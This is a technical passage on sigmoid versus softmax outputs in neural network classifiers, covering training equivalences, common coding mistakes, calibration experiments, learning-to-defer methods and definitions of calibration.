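Training usually starts from small random weights. If each weight in w₁ and w₂ is drawn independently with variance s², each weight in w₁ − w₂ has variance 2s², because the variances of independent quantities add. Its standard deviation is therefore √2s, or about 1.41s.

Suppose there are 100 hidden features, all equal to 1, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Before training, the single logit then has a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between the two logits has a standard deviation of 1.41. A value one standard deviation above zero gives a probability of 0.73 with one output and 0.80 with two. The two-output network therefore starts with somewhat more extreme predictions, though they are equally uninformative. Doubling the starting variance of the single output's weights removes this difference too. If the starting weights are Gaussian,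 the two networks' starting predictions then have exactly the same distribution, although individual random draws differ.

### Weight penalties

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, commonly λ times the sum of the squared weights, to reduce overfitting. This is called weight decay. For a single output with weights u, the last layer's penalty is λ|u|², where |u|² is the sum of the squared elements of u.

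With two outputs, the same u can come from many pairs of vectors. Any pair whose difference is u has the form w₁ = m + u/2 and w₂ = m − u/2, where m is their average. The penalty is then

λ(|w₁|² + |w₂|²) = λ(2|m|² + |u|²/2)

The average m does not affect the probabilities, so the penalty can shrink it to zero. The remaining penalty is (λ/2)|u|², half the penalty on the single output. For example, if u is one weight of 3, a single output has a penalty of 9λ, while two outputs with weights of 1.5 and −1.5 have a total penalty of 4.5λ.

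This changes the probabilities even after training has converged. In the example of the 100 patients, one feature with the value 1 can stand for the symptom, with no bias. Without a penalty, both designs output 0.90. With λ = 0.02 and the average cross-entropy as the loss, the single sigmoid outputs about 0.84 and the softmax about 0.86. The softmax's weaker penalty gives the better estimate here because the true frequency is 0.90. On a small sample where the unpenalised network is overconfident, the sigmoid's stronger penalty could give the better estimate. Halving λ for the last layer of the one-output network makes the results identical.

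Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*, a guide written for an internet discussion group, generally advises leaving one softmax output unconnected, with its logit fixed at 0. Sarle makes exceptions for weight decay, Bayesian estimation and other methods that require the weights to be "treated on an equal basis". Bayesian estimation starts from a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, and updates it with the training data.

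For two classes, the exception concerns only the strength of the penalty. Whichever output the designer fixes at 0, the penalty on the other is λ|u|², so neither class has an advantage. The Bayesian case works the same way. Independent Gaussian priors with variance s² on both sets of weights are equivalent to one Gaussian prior with variance 2s² on the difference. (With three or more classes, the choice of which output to fix does matter, because the penalty no longer treats the classes alike.)

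Sarle also warns that the redundant weights slow down training. The second output adds computation, but very little in a large network. With plain gradient descent and a fixed step size, the probabilities move further per step with two outputs than with one, as the patient example showed.

### Matching the two designs

The settings below make a single sigmoid output behave like two softmax outputs under plain gradient descent. They apply only to the last layer, including its bias if the two-output design treats its biases the same way.

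| Setting for the last layer | Two softmax outputs | Matching single sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | η | 2η |
| Variance of starting weights | s² | 2s² |
| Squared-weight penalty | λ | λ/2 |

Multiplying the single logit by √2 before the sigmoid, while keeping the original settings, matches the two-output design in starting weights, weight penalty and gradient step. The single logit is then √2 v·h, where v = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. If w₁ and w₂ have independent starting weights with variance s², so does v. The penalty λ|v|² equals (λ/2)|w₁ − w₂|², as required. A gradient step changes v by −η√2(q − t)h, so it changes √2 v by −2η(q − t)h, the same step as in the two-output design.

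Many developers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Without a penalty in the loss, the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are always equal and opposite, and so are their steps, so w₁ − w₂ again moves twice as far as a single weight vector would. Doubling the last layer's step size therefore still works, but the √2 factor does not, because Adam largely cancels changes in the scale of the gradient. Adding a penalty makes the match approximate, since the gradients of w₁ and w₂ are then exact opposites only if the weights are.

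Calvin University similarly cautions in its course notes that penalties and optimisers may cause differences in practice, though probably small ones. The derivations support this and show that most of the differences come from settings a developer can adjust. They give no reason to expect either design to be better calibrated once both are well tuned.

### Two independent sigmoids

A network can also have two outputs, each with its own sigmoid, trained on the targets (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. Unlike softmax outputs, these need not sum to one.

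If training is exact, the two separate sigmoid outputs are p and 1 − p, so their logits are opposite numbers, a and −a. When the last layer starts with opposite weights and biases, or with all of them at zero, plain gradient descent keeps them opposite at every step, because the errors q₁ − t₁ and q₂ − t₂ are also opposite. The summed loss is then exactly twice the loss of a single sigmoid. In ordinary training, random starting weights break this symmetry, and the outputs may still not sum to one when training stops. The mismatch can be small, as in Richard and Lippmann's perceptron, whose separate outputs summed to nearly one.

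Applying a softmax to these two logits after training makes the network overconfident, even if both sigmoid outputs are perfectly calibrated. The softmax uses the difference between the logits, a − (−a) = 2a, which doubles the logit and squares the odds. For example, a sigmoid output of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.386. The softmax raises the odds to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94.

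There are several ways to combine two sigmoid outputs that don't sum to 1. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to class 1 and 0.3 to class 2. Dividing by the sum gives 0.73 for class 1. Taking the sigmoid of half the difference between the logits gives 0.75, while applying a softmax to the logits gives 0.90. The first two methods leave the outputs unchanged if they already sum to 1, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. In *Probabilities for LogisticRegression and LDA*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, Tom (2019) explains that the library divides by the sum when it combines separate two-class models.

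Sarle rejects a common argument for separate sigmoids, that an input unlike anything in the training data can be recognized because every output will be small. He argues that a network has to extrapolate for such an input, so its outputs may be all small, all large or any mixture.

### Experiments with one and two outputs

Few published experiments compare a single sigmoid with two softmax outputs on the same two-class task. Perez Martell, Ziesel and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised promoter recognition*, made this comparison with networks that identify promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene copying begins. They trained networks with each output layer and its matching cross-entropy loss, using a step size of 0.001 for all models. Training ended after 50 passes through the data, or earlier if performance had not improved for five passes.

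In most of the models Perez Martell and colleagues tested, the sigmoid gave slightly higher precision, the share of predicted promoters that are real. The softmax gave higher sensitivity, the share of real promoters that the network finds, and its results fluctuated less. They present this result only as a plot and did not measure calibration.

The comparison does not show why the results differed. Both designs used the same step size, which made the last layer's effective step twice as large with the softmax, and the rule for stopping early could amplify the effect. The softmax networks gained sensitivity and lost precision, as they would with a lower decision threshold, so they may simply have given slightly higher probabilities to promoters overall. Choosing the larger of two softmax outputs is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, because the outputs sum to one. Perez Martell and colleagues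 set that threshold for the sigmoid, which they write needs one, but they write that the softmax does not.

Moustakidis and colleagues say they evaluated networks with one and two outputs, but they do not report separate results for them. The number of outputs was one of the settings in their random search, along with the step size, the optimiser and the kind of network. In their final system, which averages five networks, a randomly chosen simulated signal has about a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen noise event. This figure measures how well the system ranks cases, which does not depend on calibration.

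Their search also included networks trained with inverted labels, so that noise became the positive class. Inverting the labels only reverses the sign of a single sigmoid's logit. They counted both output type and label inversion as sources of diversity when choosing networks to combine, although neither changes which probabilities a network can represent.

The step size can affect a comparison between sigmoid and softmax outputs. *The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks* (2015) compared separate sigmoids trained with squared error against a softmax on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with ten classes. The test error was about 1.0% for the sigmoids and 1.1% for the softmax, but the best step size for the softmax was about ten times smaller. Using the step size tuned for one design to train the other could have produced a much larger difference in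 error.

The loss probably explains part of that gap in step sizes. For squared error with a sigmoid, the derivative with respect to the logit is 2q(1 − q)(q − t), which is at most half the derivative for cross-entropy and far smaller when q is near 0 or 1. Because the experiment changes both the output layer and the loss, it cannot isolate the effect of either. The paper concludes only that both combinations are worth trying on a given problem.

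In *One hot encoding outputs in binary classification*, a discussion on the forum of the machine learning course fast.ai, users report faster convergence and higher accuracy with two outputs than with one. The doubled step should speed up convergence. The users don't describe controlling for step size or random starting weights, so their reports are weak evidence that the second output itself helps. In *Why use binary output versus having two output units?*, another discussion on the same forum, the course's teacher gives convenience as the only reason for using two outputs, since the same code then works for more classes.

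None of these comparisons shows that either design is better calibrated. With fully matched settings, the two networks would produce the same probabilities apart from rounding, so testing them that way would be uninteresting. A useful experiment would tune the step size and penalty separately for each design, repeat the training from many random starts and measure calibration on new data. The result would be about how well common default settings suit each design.

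### Common coding mistakes

Coding errors can have much larger effects than any of these training differences. The simplest is applying softmax to a single output, which always gives 1 because the output's exponential is divided by itself. The derivative is then zero whatever the weights are, so the network cannot learn. It would still be right for 90% of the 100 patients because it predicts that everyone is ill, so the mistake might not be obvious from its accuracy.

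Another mistake is to apply the output function twice. *Two output nodes for binary classification*, a discussion on the forum of the software library PyTorch, recommends passing logits directly to the loss. PyTorch's usual losses for one and two outputs, BCEWithLogitsLoss and CrossEntropyLoss, already apply the sigmoid and softmax, respectively.

If a developer adds a softmax layer anyway, the loss treats its outputs q and 1 − q as logits. Their difference, 2q − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so the probability inside the loss can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. If the true probability is 0.6, training must set q to 0.70 to match it. If the true probability is above 0.73, training pushes q towards 1. The softmax layer's output is therefore badly overconfident when read as a class probability, even though training worked as the code specified.

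Applying the sigmoid twice is worse. The loss then receives a logit between 0 and 1, which can only represent probabilities from 0.5 to 0.73. When the true probability is 0.6, the best output of the sigmoid layer is 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 picks the less likely class.

The two designs also need targets in different forms. For a single output, PyTorch requires targets of the same shape as the outputs. For two outputs, it requires the number of the correct class, 0 or 1, for each case. In *One or two output neurons for binary classification?*, a forum discussion about the library MXNet, a user combined two outputs with the loss for a single output and got an error about mismatched shapes. Turning each target into a pair such as (1, 0) may remove such an error, but if the loss applies a sigmoid to each output, the network is then trained as two independent sigmoids. If the program later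 applies a softmax to get probabilities, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94.

Converting a trained two-output softmax model to one sigmoid output requires applying the sigmoid to the first logit minus the second. For logits of 1.2 and −0.3, this gives 0.818, while applying the sigmoid to the first logit alone gives 0.77. If a weight penalty has made the logits opposite, at 0.75 and −0.75, using the first logit alone gives 0.68. Reversing the subtraction swaps the classes. *Binary vs. Multi-Class Logistic Regression* (2018), a blog post that otherwise proves the equivalence correctly, swaps the sigmoid and one minus the sigmoid in its final vector of probabilities.

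With a single output, the right threshold depends on whether the code compares it with the logit or the probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so comparing the logit with 0.5 sets the threshold at a probability of 0.62.

Sarle describes an older habit of using 0.1 and 0.9 as training targets instead of 0 and 1. The outputs then estimate the average target rather than the class probability. For the 100 patients, that average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 recovers the probability of 0.9.

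The exponentials of large logits can also exceed the range of the computer's arithmetic. In the 16-bit format that some networks use, exp(12) is already too large to represent. Computing the softmax of the logits 12 and 10.5 directly would therefore fail, but subtracting 12 from both first gives 0 and −1.5, whose exponentials are 1 and 0.22. The output is again 0.818.

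## With three or more classes, should outputs share a softmax or have separate sigmoids?

One sigmoid output and two softmax outputs can represent the same probabilities with the same loss when there are two classes. With three or more classes, a softmax network and a network with independent sigmoids have the same number of outputs, but their losses differ and their logits mean different things.

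### The two losses

Let y be the true class of an input and zₖ the logit for class k. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write the two cross-entropy losses in a form that makes them easy to compare:

softmax loss = −z_y + ln Σ exp(zₖ)

sigmoid loss = −z_y + Σ ln(1 + exp(zₖ))

The first term is the same in both losses and falls as the logit of the true class rises. The second term keeps the logits from growing. In the softmax loss it depends on all the logits together, while in the sigmoid loss it is a sum with a separate term for each logit.

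The derivative of either loss with respect to a logit is the output minus the target, but the outputs differ, so the derivatives do too. The table uses the object from the first section, with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −3.0, and assumes it is a star.

| Class | Logit | Softmax output | Derivative | Sigmoid output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (true) | 2.0 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
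| Galaxy | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Quasar | −3.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The softmax loss is 0.21. The sigmoid loss is 1.15, and most of it comes from the galaxy output. The softmax derivatives add up to zero, so a training step raises some logits and lowers others. The sigmoid derivatives add up to 0.55, so a step also lowers the logits on average.

Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, describe this as the difference between relative and absolute scores. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one input has logits of 5, 2 and 2 while another has −2, −5 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax gives the true class 0.91 for both inputs, and the derivatives are identical. With sigmoids, the first input has outputs of 0.88 for both wrong classes, and training mainly lowers those. The second has an output of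 0.12 for the true class, and training mainly raises it.

### The same probabilities from different logits

If every input belongs to exactly one class, the true class probabilities minimize the expected loss for both a softmax and separate sigmoids. The second section showed this for the softmax and for a single sigmoid output, and the result extends to several sigmoids because their summed loss treats each output separately. At the minimum, the sigmoid outputs therefore also add up to one. Reaching this minimum requires unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the probabilities.

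Softmax and sigmoid networks produce these outputs from different logits. Take an input with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An ideal softmax network has logits of ln 0.6, ln 0.3 and ln 0.1, or −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, plus any constant added to all three. An ideal sigmoid network's logits are the log-odds of each class against the other two, or 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20. The gap between the first two logits is 0.69 in the softmax network and 1.25 in the sigmoid network.

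The lowest possible losses also differ. For this input they are 0.90 with the softmax and 1.61 with the sigmoids, even though the probabilities are equally correct. To compare two trained networks by their loss, one has to convert their outputs to class probabilities and then apply the same loss to both.

### Reading the outputs the wrong way

As with two classes, applying a softmax to the logits of a sigmoid network gives the wrong probabilities. Exponentiating a sigmoid's logit gives the odds of its class, so the softmax divides each class's odds by the sum of the odds. If the sigmoids give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the odds are 1.5, 0.43 and 0.11, which add up to 2.04, and the softmax gives 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05.

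The sigmoids were trained on data in which every input had exactly one class, so applying the softmax to their outputs accounts for that fact a second time. This calculation would be right if the sigmoids described independent events and we then learned that exactly one of them had happened. The chance that only the first event happened would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378. The chances for the other two would be 0.108 and 0.028, and dividing each of the three by their sum gives the same 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05.

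The error tends to grow with the number of classes. With two classes, a correct 0.6 becomes 0.69. With 1,000 classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 999, a correct 0.6 becomes 0.79 and a correct 0.9 becomes 0.99. The order of the classes stays the same, so measuring accuracy does not reveal the mistake.

Dividing each sigmoid output by the sum of the outputs again avoids this. If all the outputs are too high by the same factor, as with 0.66, 0.33 and 0.11, the division corrects them completely. If only one is wrong, the division spreads the error to the others. For example, outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, which improves the first probability but makes the other two worse.

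Some programs report the largest sigmoid as the confidence without dividing by the sum of the outputs. *SLOVA* (2022) points out that this number can be high even when a second class also has a high output. It proposes using the probability that the predicted class applies and no other does. For outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, this score is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.17, compared with 0.51 after dividing by the sum. The low score is a useful warning here, but it is not a class probability. Even if the outputs are the exact class probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score for the first class is only 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378. *SLOVA* adds a calibration step to handle ordinary inputs.

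The opposite mistake is to apply sigmoids to the logits of a softmax network. The softmax loss does not determine the sigmoid values, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax outputs and the loss unchanged. For example, adding 5 to the logits 2.0, 0.5 and −3.0 raises their sigmoids from 0.88, 0.62 and 0.05 to 0.999, 0.996 and 0.88.

Networks trained with softmax and sigmoid losses can have very different logits even when their accuracy is similar. In *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification* (2024), Li, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, with each loss on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then looked for a single threshold for all images that would have the true class's logit above it and every other logit at or below it. The best threshold for the softmax network was 12.1,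 which worked for 34.5% of images. For the sigmoid network it was −0.4, equivalent to an output of 0.40, and it worked for 66.9%. Ordinary accuracy was 76.7% for the softmax network and 77.1% for the sigmoid network. The test does not measure calibration, and it favours sigmoids because it compares logits across images, while the softmax loss does not fix their overall level.

### Inputs with several true labels

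Softmax outputs cannot all be high, so they do not suit inputs with several true labels. Suppose the true probabilities for a certain kind of film are 0.88 for comedy, 0.62 for romance and 0.05 for horror. Separate sigmoids can learn these numbers from films with complete genre labels. If a softmax network is trained on the same labels, with a loss of −ln q for every genre that applies, its average loss is

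−0.88 ln q₁ − 0.62 ln q₂ − 0.05 ln q₃

The outputs have to add up to one, so the loss is lowest when they are 0.57, 0.40 and 0.03, the true probabilities divided by their sum. These numbers are each genre's share of all the labels, and they don't show that most of these films are comedies and most are also romances.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, recommend sigmoids for real-world photographs partly for this reason, and partly because some classes in large collections are very similar. They say the sigmoid design assumes that the classes are independent. Each output can be a correct probability even if they aren't, but multiplying outputs to get the probability that several classes apply does require independence. For example, 0.88 × 0.62 = 0.55 is the chance that a film is both a comedy and a romance only if the two are independent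 among such films. Otherwise, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.62.

Separate sigmoids can estimate the probability that each class is present only if the training labels include every class present in each input. For example, suppose similar photographs all show a desk and a monitor, but annotators gave each photograph only one label, choosing "desk" for 60% and "monitor" for 40%. The softmax and sigmoid losses are then both lowest when the outputs are 0.6 for "desk" and 0.4 for "monitor", because the unchosen label's target is 0 each time. These outputs estimate the probability that annotators chose each label. With complete labels, the sigmoids would learn 1 for both objects, while the softmax could do no better than 0.5 for each.

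Some ImageNet images fit more than one class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had people reassess the labels of its validation images for *Are we done with ImageNet?*, choosing among candidates that several networks had predicted. They ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. About 29% of the images they relabelled showed several objects or fitted classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Under the new labels, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the accepted ones.

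Beyer and colleagues also trained networks with each loss on the original single labels. After 270 passes through the training data, ResNet-50 classified 76.9% of images correctly with the softmax and 77.8% with sigmoids, judged by the original labels. Judged by the new labels, the accuracies were 82.9% and 83.9%. Sigmoids were more accurate for all three network sizes and all three training lengths, by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

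The advantage of sigmoids probably doesn't come from allowing several objects in one image. Models with either loss were trained on single labels, so their ideal outputs were the same. If allowing several objects explained the advantage, it should also have been clearly larger under the new labels, which accept several answers. Averaged over all the comparisons, the advantage was 0.6 points under the old labels and 0.7 under the new ones.

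A second experiment suggests that noisy labels are part of the explanation. Beyer and colleagues removed the training images whose labels disagreed with a stronger network's predictions, about 10% of the total. The sigmoids were still ahead in every comparison, but their average advantage under the old labels fell from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Since the ideal outputs are the same for both losses, the rest of the advantage must also come from training. These results concern accuracy, so they do not establish which loss gives better probabilities.

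### Why real networks differ

A network too simple to represent the true probabilities will make different errors with a softmax than with separate sigmoids. In a problem like one in Richard and Lippmann's simulations, three equally common classes have a single input x, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean −2, 0 or 2, depending on the class. If each logit must be a straight-line function of x, a softmax can represent the probabilities exactly, with logits of −2x − 2, 0 and 2x − 2. At x = 0, it correctly gives the middle class a probability of 0.79.

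Separate sigmoids cannot do this, because the probability of the middle class rises towards x = 0 and then falls, while a sigmoid of a straight line can only rise or only fall. Its best fit is a constant 0.33. At x = 0, the outer two outputs are about 0.1 each, so dividing by the sum of all three outputs raises the middle class to about 0.6, closer to the true value but still too low. Hidden layers remove the problem if they learn suitable features, such as the square of x. The choice between softmax and separate sigmoids therefore limits a deep network much less than a linear classifier.

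The two designs also start training with different outputs and losses. With 1,000 classes and logits near zero, every softmax output is about 0.001, but every sigmoid output is about 0.5. The sigmoid loss starts at 693, almost all of it from the 999 wrong classes, while the softmax loss starts at 6.9. Kornblith and colleagues avoid the large starting loss by setting every starting bias to −ln 1000, so that the sigmoids also start at about 0.001, with a loss of 7.9. Some software also averages the sigmoid loss over the classes instead of summing it, which makes every derivative 1,000 times smaller here. A step size that works for one design can then fail badly for the other.

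With real data, a flexible network may fit nearly every training label. Li and colleagues (2025) prove that the softmax and sigmoid losses then lead to the same arrangement of features. Their theorem assumes that the classes are equally common, that large weights and features are penalised, and that the features of each training case can take any value. At the minimum of either loss, all cases of a class have identical features, and the centres of the classes are equally far apart. Only the biases differ, because the sigmoid loss has one best value for them, while the softmax loss without a penalty on the biases is equally low for any value they all share.

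The theorem describes networks that can separate the training classes completely. It does not cover inputs whose correct class probability is, for example, 0.6, so it gives no reason to expect either design to be better calibrated. Li and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss reaches the arrangement in the theorem faster in practice, because it pushes the true-class logits of all images above a common level and the other logits below it. They report that it gives more compact classes and higher test accuracy.

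### A controlled comparison of calibration

Kornblith and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with nine losses, choosing the length of training separately for each loss. Over eight runs per loss, accuracy was 77.0% with the softmax and 77.9% with sigmoids. The sigmoid networks seem to have overfitted a little less, since their training accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.2% compared with 93.6%.

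To measure calibration, they trained three networks per loss and set aside 50,046 training images for temperature scaling. They divided each sigmoid output by the sum of the outputs, so the error of applying a softmax to sigmoid logits does not affect the comparison. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed with 15 bins) and the average cross-entropy of the class probabilities. The last two columns give the results after temperature scaling.

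| Training loss | ECE | Cross-entropy | ECE after scaling | Cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.073 | 0.981 | 0.027 | 0.917 |
| Sigmoids | 0.044 | 0.944 | 0.019 | 0.914 |

Before scaling, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points with the softmax and 4.4 with sigmoids. The three networks trained with each loss differed from one another far less than the two designs did. Scaling improved both designs, reduced the gap between them from 2.9 points to 0.8, and removed more than 90% of their difference in cross-entropy. Fitting a single number could therefore give the softmax network most of the sigmoids' advantage in probability quality.

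Kornblith and colleagues call the losses' effects on calibration mixed and found no clear relationship between calibration and accuracy, so accuracy may not explain the result. Softmax with a penalty on large logits was more accurate than plain softmax, at 77.7%, but had the worst ECE of the losses measured, 0.090. Label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers, had the best ECE before scaling, 0.016. Its ECE rose to 0.044 after scaling, because scaling minimises cross-entropy and not ECE.

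This is good evidence for one network on one dataset, with one way of turning sigmoids into probabilities. It does not show how well calibrated the sigmoids were before the division. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (2020) also favours sigmoids, reporting similar accuracy and better calibration on corrupted images. The comparisons from 2024 and 2025 support the small gain in accuracy, but they focus on thresholds and features, so they neither confirm nor overturn the calibration result.

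Valdenegro-Toro, by contrast, lists one-vs-all formulations among the causes of miscalibration. The example is support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. Sigmoids that share hidden layers and are trained with cross-entropy do output probabilities, though these may not add up to one.

### Classifiers that can defer to an expert

A dispute about learning to defer shows what can go wrong when the output layer doesn't match the probabilities it should estimate. In this task, a system either classifies an input itself or passes it to a human expert. The best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable class. The system therefore needs the class probabilities, which add up to one, and the probability e that the expert is right, which is a separate number between 0 and 1.

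In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a softmax with one output for each class and one more for deferring. The loss is −ln q for the true class, plus −ln q for the deferral output whenever the expert is right. This is the same situation as the softmax trained on several film genres, since two outputs can have a target of 1. The ideal outputs are again the probabilities divided by their sum, which is now 1 + e. The ideal deferral output is

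s = e/(1 + e)

and solving for e gives e = s/(1 − s). An expert who is right 75% of the time should produce a deferral output of 0.43.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this estimate of e exceeds 1 whenever s exceeds 0.5, which a softmax allows. The formula also magnifies errors in s. For a perfect expert, s should be 0.5, but an output of 0.55 gives an estimate of 1.22. An estimate above 1 is not a probability, though the decision to defer may still be right.

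They tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they lowered those estimates to 1, the ECE for the expert's correctness was 7.58%.

Their alternative uses a separate sigmoid for each class and another for deferring to the expert. The deferral sigmoid's target is 1 when the expert is right and 0 otherwise, so its output estimates e directly and cannot exceed 1. The ECE fell to 3.01%. The predicted error rates were also much closer to the true ones in a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the simulated expert was a network that also received patient information.

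With separate sigmoids, the class outputs no longer have to add up to one. Verma and Nalisnick acknowledge this drawback and use only the largest output as a probability. They also expect that separate sigmoids may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) reply in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem comes from treating the deferral output like just another class, not from the softmax. They prove that any loss of this general form that does so gives an estimate of e with no upper limit, even if the loss is built from ordinary separate sigmoids. If every label and every correct expert answer counts as a complete training example for all the sigmoids, the deferral sigmoid also learns e/(1 + e). Verma and Nalisnick's version works because it treats the deferral output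 differently.

Cao and colleagues then repair the softmax in the same spirit. The class probabilities come from a softmax over the class logits alone. The deferral output is

exp(d) / (exp(d) + Σ exp(zₖ) − max exp(zₖ))

where d is the deferral logit and the sum and maximum cover only the classes. The loss is the ordinary softmax loss for the class plus a two-class cross-entropy for whether the expert is right.

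Suppose the exponentials of three class logits are 6, 3 and 1, so the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If exp(d) is 12, the estimate for the expert is 12/(12 + 10 − 6) = 0.75, which exceeds 0.6, so the system should defer. If exp(d) is 6, the estimate is 6/10 = 0.6, the same as the probability of the most likely class. Because the denominator leaves out the largest class exponential, the estimate for the expert exceeds the largest class probability exactly when d exceeds the largest class logit, so the system can decide by comparing logits.

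Cao and colleagues compared four methods, capping estimates at 1. The table shows the ECE, in per cent, of each method's estimates of the probability that the expert is correct. In the first two columns, a simulated expert is right 94% or 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and guesses on the rest. The other two datasets, one of social media posts and one of noisy photographs, include information from real human annotators.

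| Method | CIFAR-100, 94% expert | CIFAR-100, 75% expert | HateSpeech | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 11.1 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| Sigmoids, deferral treated as a class | 7.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 11.7 |
| Sigmoids of Verma and Nalisnick | 7.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| Softmax of Cao and colleagues | 6.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 8.1 |

The repaired softmax has the lowest error in each column, but on HateSpeech and CIFAR-100 with the 75% expert, its lead over Verma and Nalisnick's sigmoids is small compared with the variation between runs. The repaired softmax also deferred less often. With the 94% expert, it classified 85% of the images itself, compared with 70% for those sigmoids, at about the same overall error rate.

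These results refute the claim that a softmax cannot give valid probabilities in this task, but they don't show that the treatment of the deferral output explains all of the original problem. The sigmoids in the second row have the same theoretical defect as the original softmax, yet their error was less than half as large in three of the four columns and close to half as large for ImageNet-16H. Something about training with a softmax that the theorem doesn't cover must also have contributed.

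## Which calibration claim is being tested?

Kornblith and colleagues compared softmax and sigmoid networks by the gap between confidence and accuracy, which depends only on the largest output for each photograph. Verma and Nalisnick instead checked the calibration of the estimated probability that an expert is right. A classifier can pass one calibration test and fail another, so a calibration result means little unless we know which claim was tested.

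### Five definitions

Let q₁, …, q_K be the outputs for K classes and Y the true class. The predicted class ŷ is the one with the largest output, and that output is the confidence c. The plain-language explanations below use the example of a network that gives an object in the sky 0.7 for star, 0.2 for galaxy and 0.1 for quasar.

- Calibration of the positive-class probability, for two classes: P(Y = 1 | q₁) = q₁. Of all cases with an output of 0.7 for class 1, 70% belong to class 1.
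- Confidence calibration: P(Y = ŷ | c) = c. Of all objects that the network classifies with a confidence of 0.7, it gets 70% right, counting predicted stars, galaxies and quasars together.
- Top-label calibration: P(Y = ŷ | ŷ, c) = c. Of the objects that the network classifies as stars with a confidence of 0.7, 70% are stars, and likewise for every other class and confidence.
- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = k | q_k) = q_k for every class k. Of all objects with an output of 0.2 for galaxy, 20% are galaxies, whichever class has the largest output.
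- Whole-vector calibration: P(Y = k | q₁, …, q_K) = q_k for every class k. Of all objects with exactly the outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 70% are stars, 20% are galaxies and 10% are quasars.

The names vary confusingly between papers. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, coined the term "confidence calibration" for what Guo and colleagues had called perfect calibration. The definition of top-label calibration above comes from Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, but other papers use "top-label" for confidence calibration. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, list more such clashes. Some papers use "marginal calibration" for the class-wise condition, but they reserve it for the much weaker condition that the average output for each class equals the frequency of that class. Richard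 and Lippmann suggested checking this weaker condition.

*Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) defines calibration differently, as a match between the output and the true probability for each input, which is the instance-wise property from the first section. A model that always outputs the class frequencies satisfies all the definitions listed above but usually not this one.

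### Which claims imply which

Whole-vector calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration, and top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. These implications hold because merging groups that have the same rate leaves the rate unchanged. For example, objects with an output of 0.2 for galaxy can have different outputs for star and quasar. If 20% are galaxies in every group that shares a whole vector, then 20% are galaxies when we merge those groups. Similarly, if the network is correct for 70% of the stars, 70% of the galaxies and 70% of the quasars it predicts with an output of 0.7, it is correct for 70% of those predictions together.

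Resin and colleagues show that no other implications hold among the four multi-class conditions. The averaging argument does not work in reverse, because errors in separate groups can cancel out when the groups merge.

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate this with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, always with a confidence of 0.6. The prediction of disease 1 is right for 20% of the patients who receive it, and the prediction of disease 2 is always right. The model is right for 60% of patients overall, so its confidence error is 0. Its top-label error is 0.4, because the accuracy of each prediction differs from 0.6 by 0.4. A patient with a prediction of disease 1 wants to know how often that prediction is right, which is 20% of the time, even though the model's confidence of 0.6 is confidence-calibrated.

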